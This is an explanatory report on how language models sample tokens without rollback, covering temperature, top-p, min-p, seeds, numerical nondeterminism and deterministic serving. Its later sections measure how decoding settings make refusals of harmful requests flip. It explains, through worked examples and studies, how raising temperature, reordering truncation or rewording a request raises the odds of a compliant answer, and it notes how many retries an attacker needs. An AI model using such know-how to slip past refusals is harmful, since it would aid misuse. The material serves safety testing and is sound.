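# Random sampling and the lack of rollback in language models: effects on predictability and security

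## How a language model chooses each token

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and computes what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do software agents that write code or operate other programs. The model produces an answer in small pieces, from left to right. At each step, a selection procedure picks the next piece, usually at random, with more likely pieces chosen more often. The model then continues from the extended text, without revising what it has already written.

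Because each token is chosen randomly, the same question can get different answers, and a tester who sees one safe answer has seen only one of the possible responses. The model also doesn't revise tokens it has already chosen, so an unlucky early choice stays in the text and affects the rest. Anyone who wants to predict what a model will do, or to keep it from producing harmful text, has to account for both facts.

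### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual size of that vocabulary on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Before each step, the model reads the prompt $x$ and the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ of the answer so far, and computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The network compresses the whole text so far into one list of numbers, multiplies that list entry by entry with a list stored for each token, and adds up the products to get that token's logit. A logit can be any real number, and a higher logit means the token is more likely.

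A formula called the softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(y_t = v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for all the answer's earlier tokens, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them does not change the distribution. Because an exponential is never zero, every token has some probability, even if it would make no sense in context.

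Suppose a user asks a chat model for something harmful. At the first position of the answer, an opening that leads into a refusal ("I can't") has logit 4, an opening that complies ("Sure") has logit 1, and everything else, treated as a single option, has logit 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which give probabilities of about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. In real cases, tens of thousands of separate tokens share the remainder and a refusal can begin in several ways, but three options are enough to show how every common sampling setting works.

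The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The chain rule of probability gives the exact probability of a sequence as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If "Sure" has a probability of 4.7%, and the next two tokens of a harmful answer have probabilities of 90% and 80% given the tokens before them, the three together have a probability of about 3.4%.

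### The generation loop and the meaning of "no rollback"

Autoregressive generation, the technical name for writing in this way, repeats four operations:

1. Compute the next-token distribution for the prompt and the answer so far.
2. Choose one token.
3. Append it to the answer.
4. Stop if it is the end token, a special vocabulary entry that marks the end of an answer, or if the answer has reached a length limit. Otherwise go back to the first operation.

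"No rollback" means that none of these operations removes or changes a token, and that every later step takes the prefix, the part of the answer already written, as given. Aboulalaâ states this formally for a model that reads at most a fixed number $L$ of tokens at once, its context window. From a window $(w_1, \dots, w_L)$, the loop can move only to a window $(w_2, \dots, w_L, v)$. The oldest token drops out, one new token $v$ is added at the end, and the others keep their values and order. Any move that would change an earlier token has probability zero.

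In the example, the loop appends "Sure" about one time in 21. The 93.6% probability of a refusal applied only to the first position, and the loop never returns there. It now computes what is likely to follow "Sure". The model may still decline ("Sure, I see why you ask, but I can't help with that"), but the refusal has to continue from "Sure". Similarly, a model that reasons at length may write that an earlier step was wrong and try another, but both steps stay in the prefix as input for later tokens. Rollback in the strict sense would delete "Sure" and draw again from the first position. The loop has no such operation, though engineers can build a system around it that does this.

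An older method, beam search, comes closer. It extends several partial answers in parallel and drops the less probable ones, so it can discard a weak beginning before anyone reads it. Aboulalaâ reports that conversational systems had largely stopped using it by 2026 because it tends to produce short, repetitive or bland text in open-ended writing.

### Greedy decoding and temperature

The second operation, choosing a token, leaves room for different rules. Decoding is the general name for the procedure that turns next-token distributions into text. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token:

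$$y_t = \arg\max_v \; p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

With greedy decoding, the model in the example refuses every time. If its arithmetic were exact, it would also return the same full answer on every run. Arithmetic on real servers is inexact, so the answer can still vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the intentional randomness of sampling from the implementation randomness that remains under greedy decoding.

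Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable complete answer. Suppose one opening has a probability of 60% and its best continuation 50%, while a second opening has 40% and its best continuation 90%. Greedy decoding picks the first opening and produces a text with a probability of 30%, although the second would have led to one with a probability of 36%.

Sampling instead draws the token at random from the distribution, and temperature, a positive number $T$, sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw:

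$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token, which is why "temperature zero" is another name for greedy decoding. As $T$ grows, the probabilities become more equal. In the example, the refusal's logit is 3 higher than the compliant opening's, so the odds between them are $e^{3/T}$ to 1, or about 400 to 1 at temperature 0.5, 20 to 1 at temperature 1, and 4.5 to 1 at temperature 2. The three probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.03% at temperature 0.5, and 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0% at temperature 2. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the compliant opening three and a half times as likely, with no change to the model or the request. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that real models also tend to refuse less as temperature rises.

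Default temperatures mostly lie between 0.6 and 1. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) lists 0.6 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 for llama.cpp (a popular program for running models on one's own computer), and 1.0 for the programming interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic. Users cannot always change these defaults. According to *Class*, an Anthropic reference page for programmers, Claude models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature other than 1.0. Programmers who build on those models therefore cannot use greedy decoding or a low temperature such as 0.2.

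### Removing improbable tokens

Temperature never reduces a token's probability to zero. Aboulalaâ takes 3% as a typical total probability for the tail of the distribution, the many tokens that a model rates as unlikely. At that rate, a 500-token answer has about a 1 in 4 million chance of containing no tail token. Aboulalaâ adds that a single such token derails everything after it, but the calculation shows only that one is almost certain to appear, not how much harm it does.

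Truncation removes improbable tokens before the draw. Each rule defines a set $S$ of tokens to keep, gives all others probability zero, and divides the kept probabilities by their sum:

$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} p(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in S$$

The common rules differ in how they define $S$:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total reaches a threshold $a$: $\sum_{v \in S} p(v) \ge a$.
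- Min-p keeps every token that has at least a fraction $b$ of the top token's probability: $p(v) \ge b \cdot \max_u p(u)$.

Top-k keeps $k$ fixed even though the model's certainty varies. Forty candidates are far too many after "The capital of France is" but may be too few at the start of a story. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p to let the number of candidates grow and shrink with the distribution. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p, usually with $b$ between 0.05 and 0.1, for high temperatures, where top-p keeps too many unlikely tokens. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence defining a rainbow breaks off before the word "light". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3. At the higher temperature, top-p raises that only to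 38.2%, while min-p keeps just "light" and "sunlight", at 80.9% and 19.1%.

In the harmful-request example at temperature 1, top-p with a threshold of 0.9 keeps only the refusal, because its probability of 93.6% already exceeds 90%. The model then cannot choose the compliant opening. With a threshold of 0.95, the refusal alone is not enough, so top-p also keeps the compliant opening, which has a probability of 4.7% after rescaling. Min-p at 0.05 narrowly excludes the compliant opening, because its probability is $e^{-3} \approx 0.0498$ times the refusal's.

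An exact zero is a brittle safety property because rewording the request can remove it. Suppose a rewording raises the compliant opening's logit from 1 to 2. The probability of refusal drops to 86.7%, below the 0.9 threshold, so the probability of compliance jumps from zero to 11.9%. Without truncation, it would have risen from 4.7% to 11.7%, and a tester could have noticed the initial 4.7%. The zero also covers only one position, since the rule is applied to a new distribution at the next token.

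Software usually applies both temperature and truncation, and their order changes the result. For example, with temperature 2 and top-p 0.9, applying temperature first gives the refusal a probability of 73.6% and the compliant opening 16.4%. Reaching the 90% threshold takes both, so both stay, and the compliant opening ends up at 18.2%. If the software truncates first, only the refusal remains, and its probability is 100% at any temperature.

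| Setting | Refusal | Compliant opening | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| Temperature 1 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Temperature 2 | 73.6% | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0 |
| Temperature 2, then top-p 0.9 | 81.8% | 18.2% | 0 |
| Top-p 0.9, then temperature 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
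| Temperature 2, then min-p 0.05 | 73.6% | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| Min-p 0.05, then temperature 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The order in which temperature and truncation are applied doesn't affect which tokens top-k keeps, because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. It can affect which tokens top-p and min-p keep, and no order is standard everywhere. Aboulalaâ gives temperature first as the convention, while La Rosa notes that llama.cpp truncates first by default. Knowing that a model ran "at temperature 2 with top-p 0.9" is therefore not enough to work out how likely any token was. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that removes this ambiguity by cutting at the steepest early drop in the ranked logits and applying temperature afterwards. In the example, the steep drop comes right after the refusal at any temperature.

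These choices affect everyday accuracy less than the table suggests. When La Rosa ran seven open models on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Truncation helped mainly where a higher temperature had already lowered accuracy. Six of thirteen models lost 17 to 38 points on the multiple-choice test between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, mostly because their answers ran on to the length limit or never stated a result. Truncation recovered most of that loss in those of the six models on which La Rosa tried it. These tests did not measure refusals, where a difference of a few percentage points can be decisive.

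### The draw and the random seed

Once the distribution is final, the computer picks one token from it. The textbook method divides the segment from 0 to 1 into stretches, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains $u$. In the example without truncation, $u = 0.95$ gives a different result at each temperature. At temperature 0.5, the refusal's stretch runs from 0 to 0.997, so the model refuses. At temperature 1, the refusal's stretch ends at 0.936 and the compliant opening's stretch runs from there to 0.983, so the model complies. At temperature 2, $u$ falls in the stretch for "everything else".

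The Gumbel-max trick is an equivalent method that suits graphics processors. It draws a separate random number $u_v$ for each token $v$, adds the noise $-\ln(-\ln u_v)$ to $z_v/T$, and picks the token with the largest total. Aboulalaâ proves that this gives exactly the same probabilities as the temperature formula.

A generator computes the random numbers from a starting value, the seed. The same seed $s$ always yields the same sequence $u_1, u_2, \dots$, so the same seed with the same distributions reproduces the same answer. Keeping the distributions the same is the harder part. La Rosa logged a seed for every answer but still could not guarantee bit-for-bit repeats, because the server handled up to eight requests at once. A seed lets a tester replay one draw, but it is not a safeguard, because the compliant opening still has a 4.7% chance of being drawn when someone asks with another seed.

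### Why developers sample at all

Drawing at random adds a risk that greedy decoding avoids in the example, where it always refuses. The oldest argument for drawing at random anyway is that greedy text tends to get stuck repeating itself. Holtzman and colleagues found that in GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next. The loop never removes earlier repetitions, so the effect compounds.

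Later chat models repeat themselves less, but the problem came back with reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted an answer as looping if the same 30 consecutive items appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%.

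Pipis and colleagues explain looping as a result of the model learning a step badly. Suppose the training text makes the correct next move 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. A model that cannot tell the correct move from four similar ones spreads the 70% evenly over all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is now the most likely option at 30%, so greedy decoding picks it repeatedly. Sampling eventually escapes the loop but does not correct the faulty probabilities. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because at higher settings the small models stopped looping but still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

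Variety can also be the goal. A writer who asks for ten story openings wants ten different ones. In reasoning, several drafts allow a vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and returned the most common final answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of draft $i$ and $m$ the number of drafts. On a set of grade-school word problems the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. The method works when wrong solutions scatter over many answers while correct ones agree, and it needs randomness, because 40 identical greedy drafts would cast 40 identical votes. Models have improved enormously since, but the vote remains in use: *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) takes it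 as a baseline for newer methods.

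## Why the same prompt gives different answers, even at temperature zero

The same prompt can give different answers on two runs because the software drew different random numbers, the arithmetic rounded differently, or the provider changed the model or its software between runs. The rounding differences remain under greedy decoding (temperature zero), and engineers call their effect numerical nondeterminism. A customer who gets two different answers from a commercial service usually can't tell from the texts which cause was responsible.

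### How rounding changes a word

A computer stores a number with a fixed count of significant digits and rounds after every addition. Suppose it keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. The order of addition has changed the sum:

$$(a + b) + c \neq a + (b + c)$$

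Language models commonly run in BF16, a number format that keeps 8 significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives a total of about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. FP32, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, gives the same total in both orders.

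Every logit is a sum of many products, and the network's earlier layers compute similar sums. A graphics processor (GPU) can speed up a long sum by splitting it into parts, adding each part on a separate core and combining the subtotals. The small programs that do this are called kernels, and how they split a sum depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums, but in a small one that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel divides each sum among several cores, which changes the order of addition.

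*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, traced the varying answers to the size of the batches in which a server processes requests. In its test, the result for one row of a matrix changed when the GPU processed that row alone instead of in a batch of 2,048. Batch size depends on the load from other users, which a single user can't control, so it affects that user's answer as if at random. If all the users sent exactly the same requests again, in the same batches, the server would return the same answers. Servers that use other kinds of processor are also affected by batch size. Many engineers had instead blamed GPU cores for finishing in an unpredictable order, with subtotals added as they arrive. The post showed that this doesn't explain the variation in ordinary text generation, because the kernels involved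 almost never add subtotals in order of arrival, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits each time.

Rounding differences are usually too small to change which token ranks first, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of a pair of greedy runs recorded by Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other run, after the same text, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first run therefore chose "know" and the second chose "have", and because the loop never revises a chosen token, the two runs continued from different prefixes.

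### How far greedy answers diverge

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model from Alibaba. It ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

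Both continuations are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The count of 80 also treats two texts as distinct if they differ by one comma, so it doesn't measure how often the meaning changes.

The split of 992 to 8 is a poor estimate of the model's own probabilities. Rounding can swap two tokens only if their probabilities are nearly equal, so a random draw at temperature 1 would have picked them about equally often. Repeated greedy runs show how often the server's load changed which token ranked first. Testers therefore can't learn how likely a model is to write something by running it many times at temperature zero.

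Yuan and colleagues tested whether such differences change scores as well as wording. They ran four small open models, two of them reasoning models, with greedy decoding on 12 server configurations, which varied in GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of scores across the 12 configurations on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. FP16 is a number format with 11 significant binary digits.

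| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Answer length, BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The 9-point spread amounts to fewer than three problems, because the contest has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points. Its individual answers were much less stable than its score. In BF16, the text of its answers diverged at some point between configurations on more than 90% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

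Reasoning models are affected more, partly because their top two choices for the next token are often almost equally likely. They also write more, so there are more chances for a near-tie. In these tests they could write up to 32,768 tokens, while the other two models were limited to 2,048.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that rounding makes randomly sampled evaluations noisier, so researchers who use BF16 need more runs, but the evidence for this is weaker. With 16 sampled answers to each AIME problem (480 in total), the mean score in BF16 varied by 0.6 to 1.7 points across configurations. Chance alone could produce that much variation, since the mean of 480 independent answers, each with a 50% chance of being right, has a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Rounding may only have replaced one set of random draws with another equally typical set.

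### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Engineers remove the effect of server load by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in its test model that involve long sums: matrix multiplication, a normalization step, and attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. For attention, it fixed the size of each part of the sum and let the number of parts vary. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 entries into four parts of 250, but into two parts of 500 when the server is busier. The batch-invariant kernel always splits them into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

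With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but they ran more slowly. On a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, while the first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved version took 42.

Developers of serving software, which runs models for many users at once, soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that deterministic mode slowed SGLang, one of the two best-known open-source serving programs, by 34% on average. In one test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) measured an overhead of up to 56% for SGLang's deterministic mode.

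In late 2026, both major programs, SGLang and vLLM, offer such a mode but leave it off by default. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describe the two modes. vLLM still labels its mode as beta, though its list of tested models now includes large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

Batch-invariant kernels don't make answers match across different types of GPU, because each type may use different kernels, and the circuits that multiply matrices round in their own undocumented ways. Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and it used 34% less memory than full FP32. The order of addition can still vary, but the rounding errors are so small that they rarely change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

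In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of operations. They tested seven matrix multiplications on three generations of Nvidia GPUs. Their kernels always gave bit-identical results on all three, while LayerCast never did, and they ran whole models 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. They guarantee identical results for the matrix multiplications with the model's weights, which make up most of the computation, but not for attention.

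*LLM-42* reduces the overhead of determinism by generating text with fast ordinary kernels, regularly recomputing it in a fixed order, and redoing the tokens that don't match. This limited form of rollback is used for repeatability and adds overhead only to requests that need determinism. *Vosti* (2026) describes a verifier that examines a kernel's code to check that two runs apply the same operations, in the same order, to equal inputs. Unlike a finite set of trial runs, this check covers batch sizes no one has tested.

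### Seeds and changes by the provider

A fixed seed reliably reproduces an answer only if the arithmetic is repeatable too, because rounding differences can change which token a given random number selects. Suppose rounding moves the boundary between two tokens by 0.1 percentage points at each step. The random number then falls between the old and new boundaries about once in 1,000 tokens, so a 1,000-token answer has about a 63% chance of diverging from its replay at some point.

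SGLang combines the two. It samples with the Gumbel-max trick and computes the noise from the seed by a fixed formula, so the same prompt and seed return the same answer at any temperature. A different seed can give a different answer. vLLM's deterministic mode also accepts a seed with a temperature above zero.

Commercial providers promise much less. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its two main text interfaces, describes the seed option as only a "best effort" at repeatable sampling and now marks it as deprecated, meaning developers should stop relying on it. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses interface for new projects, but a user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* could find no seed option there. LangChain, a toolkit for building on language models, documents Google's seed option as a best effort too. *Reproducible output*,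 Microsoft's guide to the OpenAI models it hosts, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even with the same seed.

In an older reference page, Anthropic warned that answers would not be fully deterministic even at temperature zero. The company's recent models do not accept that setting. Requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can also fail if they set top-p or top-k (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026).

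Providers can also change what runs behind a model's name. Joshi and colleagues point out that they may silently roll out new or retrained versions. OpenAI attached a code called the system fingerprint to each answer to help customers notice changes it had made. The code changes when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which may happen a few times a year, according to its *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*. OpenAI has now deprecated the fingerprint as well. Customers can still look for changes by sending a fixed set of prompts many times each week and comparing how often each kind of answer comes back. A lasting shift in those frequencies would suggest a change by the provider, though a small shift would take many samples to detect.

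The prompt itself can change without the user noticing. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Meta's Llama 3.2 models inserts a date into the hidden text before the user's message. When tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the prompts seemed to give different answers on different GPUs. These differences disappeared when the date was held constant.

### Same text, same odds or same meaning

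Joshi and colleagues distinguish three goals that people tend to lump together as "consistency":

- Bitwise determinism means that every run returns exactly the same output, down to the last bit.
- Distributional reproducibility means that individual answers may differ, but each kind of answer keeps the same frequency across seeds, hardware and server load.
- Semantic stability means that the meaning or the outcome of the task stays the same, even if the wording changes or someone asks in a slightly different way.

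The Feynman answers fail the first test because they diverge at token 103, though the meaning hardly changes there. The harmful request from the previous section has the reverse problem. At temperature 1, its compliant opening appears in about one answer in 21. If that rate holds on every server and every day, the distribution is reproducible, but the user may still get either a refusal or help.

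An investigator who wants to replay an incident needs bitwise determinism. A tester who has measured a 4.7% rate of compliance needs the distribution of outputs to stay the same, or the figure soon stops applying. Safety in use depends on semantic stability, meaning that the model refuses every time, in whatever words. Joshi and colleagues call this the weakest of the three goals, but bitwise determinism does not guarantee it, because a server can return identical text for identical prompts and still answer two paraphrases of a prompt in opposite ways.

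### Reusing the random noise

A seed makes identical prompts give identical answers but does little for similar prompts. de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, addressed this by reusing the noise from the Gumbel-max trick. If two prompts give token $i$ the probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, and both draws use the same noise, the chance that both pick token $k$ is

$$P(\text{both pick } k) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq k} \max\left(\frac{p_i}{p_k}, \frac{q_i}{q_k}\right)}$$

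In the earlier example, the harmful request had a 4.7% chance of a compliant opening, and rewording it raised the chance to 11.7%. The answers to the two versions begin the same way 82% of the time with independent draws and, according to the formula, 93% of the time with shared noise.

After the first token, similar answers often use the same words at different positions, so noise tied to a position would stop helping to keep them similar. De Mijolla and colleagues instead carry most of the noise over from one token to the next and rescale it, and they prove that each answer keeps exactly the probability it had before. They tested the method on 300 questions and their paraphrases with four open models. Combining it with a second technique, which averages the model's predictions over several rewordings of the prompt, made paired answers more than 10% more similar in some cases. However, the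 averaging changes the probabilities and takes extra computation. Greedy decoding gave even more consistent answers, but de Mijolla and colleagues wanted to avoid the loss of quality many researchers associate with it.

Shared noise does not change the risk of each prompt. In the example, compliant openings still appear 4.7% of the time for the original request and 11.7% for the rewording, but now whenever the original request gets one, the rewording does too. A user who checks one answer by rephrasing the question would see the answers agree and might wrongly take that as confirmation.

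### Whether determinism is the right goal

Thinking Machines Lab treats numerical nondeterminism as a fault that engineers should fix, and rejects the view that a little more randomness is harmless in a system that is already random. The most obvious reason is debugging, since a programmer who changes some code and sees a different answer needs to know whether the change caused it. Cooper and colleagues add that firms in finance, healthcare and law must be able to reproduce a model's exact response for an audit. Besides a log of the conversation, the auditor needs the hidden text around the prompt, the same weights and software, the decoding settings and the seed, and, unless the kernels give identical results across GPU types, the same hardware.

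Rounding differences can also disrupt reinforcement learning, in which one program generates answers and another adjusts the model according to how well those answers score. If the two programs round differently, the second works with slightly wrong probabilities for the answers it learns from. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch made the model's score collapse partway through training. Either making the two programs match bit for bit or applying a standard statistical correction prevented the collapse.

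In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues argue against making language models deterministic. They argue that a model defines a distribution over answers, and that a system that shows one fixed answer per prompt hides the rest. They report that tests with a single greedy answer understate both what models can do and how easily they fail, and that rare dangerous answers appear only when testers sample many times and vary the prompt. They also object that if a model is deterministic, an attack prompt that works once will work every time.

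The argument about hidden behaviour applies to greedy decoding and to tests that look at one answer. It is much weaker against repeatable arithmetic, because bitwise determinism is compatible with sampling. On a deterministic SGLang server, a tester can send the same prompt with 1,000 different seeds, see the spread of answers, and replay any of them exactly. If one of the 1,000 answers is harmful, the tester can both find it and reproduce it.

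The point about exploits applies whenever a prompt always gets the same answer, which can happen without greedy decoding. SGLang's deterministic mode uses the seed 42 unless a request specifies another. If an operator turns the mode on and never varies the seed, everyone who sends the same prompt gets the same sampled answer, even if it is harmful. Random sampling offers only modest protection, because an attacker with a 4.7% chance of getting the model to comply needs about 21 attempts on average. A failure that occurs every time is also easier for the defender to reproduce, and its repair is easier to confirm.

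### Deterministic systems and new prompts

Determinism guarantees only that a prompt someone has already tried will get the same answer again. Greedy decoding can also make answers to untried prompts harder to predict because, like truncation, it can turn a gradual change in probability into a sudden change in behaviour.

Suppose the refusal has logit 4 and the compliant opening 3.9, with everything else at 0 as before. On a server with perfectly repeatable arithmetic, the greedy model refuses in every run, but a small rewording that raises the compliant opening to 4.1 makes it comply in every run. At temperature 1, the same rewording would raise compliance only from 47% to 52%. A thousand refusals from the greedy model give no more information than one, because none of them shows how close the two logits were. Real models also flip between refusing and complying at temperature zero, and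 small changes of wording can shift the risk considerably.

A prompt can also change without anyone rewording it. If the template inserts the current date, the model receives a new text every day, and an agent that reads web pages or files receives whatever they contain that day. Even on a bitwise deterministic server, earlier runs would not reveal the answer to a changed prompt.

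## How decoding settings change what a model refuses

In the earlier example of a harmful request, a higher temperature made the compliant opening more likely. Tests on real models confirm that decoding settings can change whether a model refuses. Sampling turns some refusals into help and also does the reverse. As Howard and colleagues note, Huang and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that changing the decoding settings alone weakens the refusals of open models.

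### Counting changed decisions

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests contained no added text designed to get past a refusal. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) and no truncation, for a total of 70,080 answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each answer to be a refusal, partial help (limited information with warnings) or full compliance.

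Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of answers that carry a request's most common label:

$$\text{SSI}(p) = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of answers to request $p$ with label $c$, and $N$ is 20. One request for copyrighted text got 11 partial answers, 7 compliant ones and 2 refusals, so its index was 11/20, or 0.55. A request whose answers all have the same label has an index of 1.

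Between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, got more than one label across the 20 answers. The average was 24.9% with three labels, and it fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, because many requests had varied only between those two labels. So for about one request in nine, a model fully complied in some answers but not in others.

Those figures combine the effects of temperature and seed. The next table gives the share of requests whose label changed across the five seeds with the temperature held fixed.

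| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Llama's flip rate more than quadrupled between temperatures 0 and 1, while Qwen 3's changed little above 0.3. These percentages also depend on the number of draws, since a sixth seed can only add flips.

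The flips at temperature 0 have two sources. One is numerical nondeterminism. Llama returned identical text in all five greedy runs for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. The other is the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and could therefore label the same text differently each time. Among requests with five identical greedy answers, the judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. It therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 greedy flips. It could have caused many more, since the same rate of mixed labels across all 876 requests would produce about 51 flips.

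Both Claude and a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the answers from two of the models, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. When Larsen kept only the answers they agreed on, the flip rate for those models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The drop is not a clean measure of judge noise, because discarding disputed answers also removes borderline answers from a model that switches between refusing and complying. Much of the instability remains after this check, but its exact size is uncertain.

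### Which requests waver

Answers to copyright requests were far less consistent than answers to any other kind. Larsen sorted the requests into topics by keyword and called a request unstable if its index was below 0.8. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests, 20% of misinformation requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Requests with obvious danger words such as "bomb" or "kill" tended to get steadier answers, while requests several sentences long tended to get less steady ones. Inconsistency about reciting a song lyric is much less dangerous than inconsistency about a request involving a bomb.

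Within each model, requests with higher compliance rates had less stable labels. Larsen takes this to mean that models answer borderline requests inconsistently, but part of the pattern follows from how the score is calculated. A request scores 1 when all 20 answers are refusals, and each compliant answer lowers the score until refusal is no longer the most common label.

Labels varied most at temperature 1.0, but full compliance was lowest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to be useful, which is plausible because the tests used no truncation.

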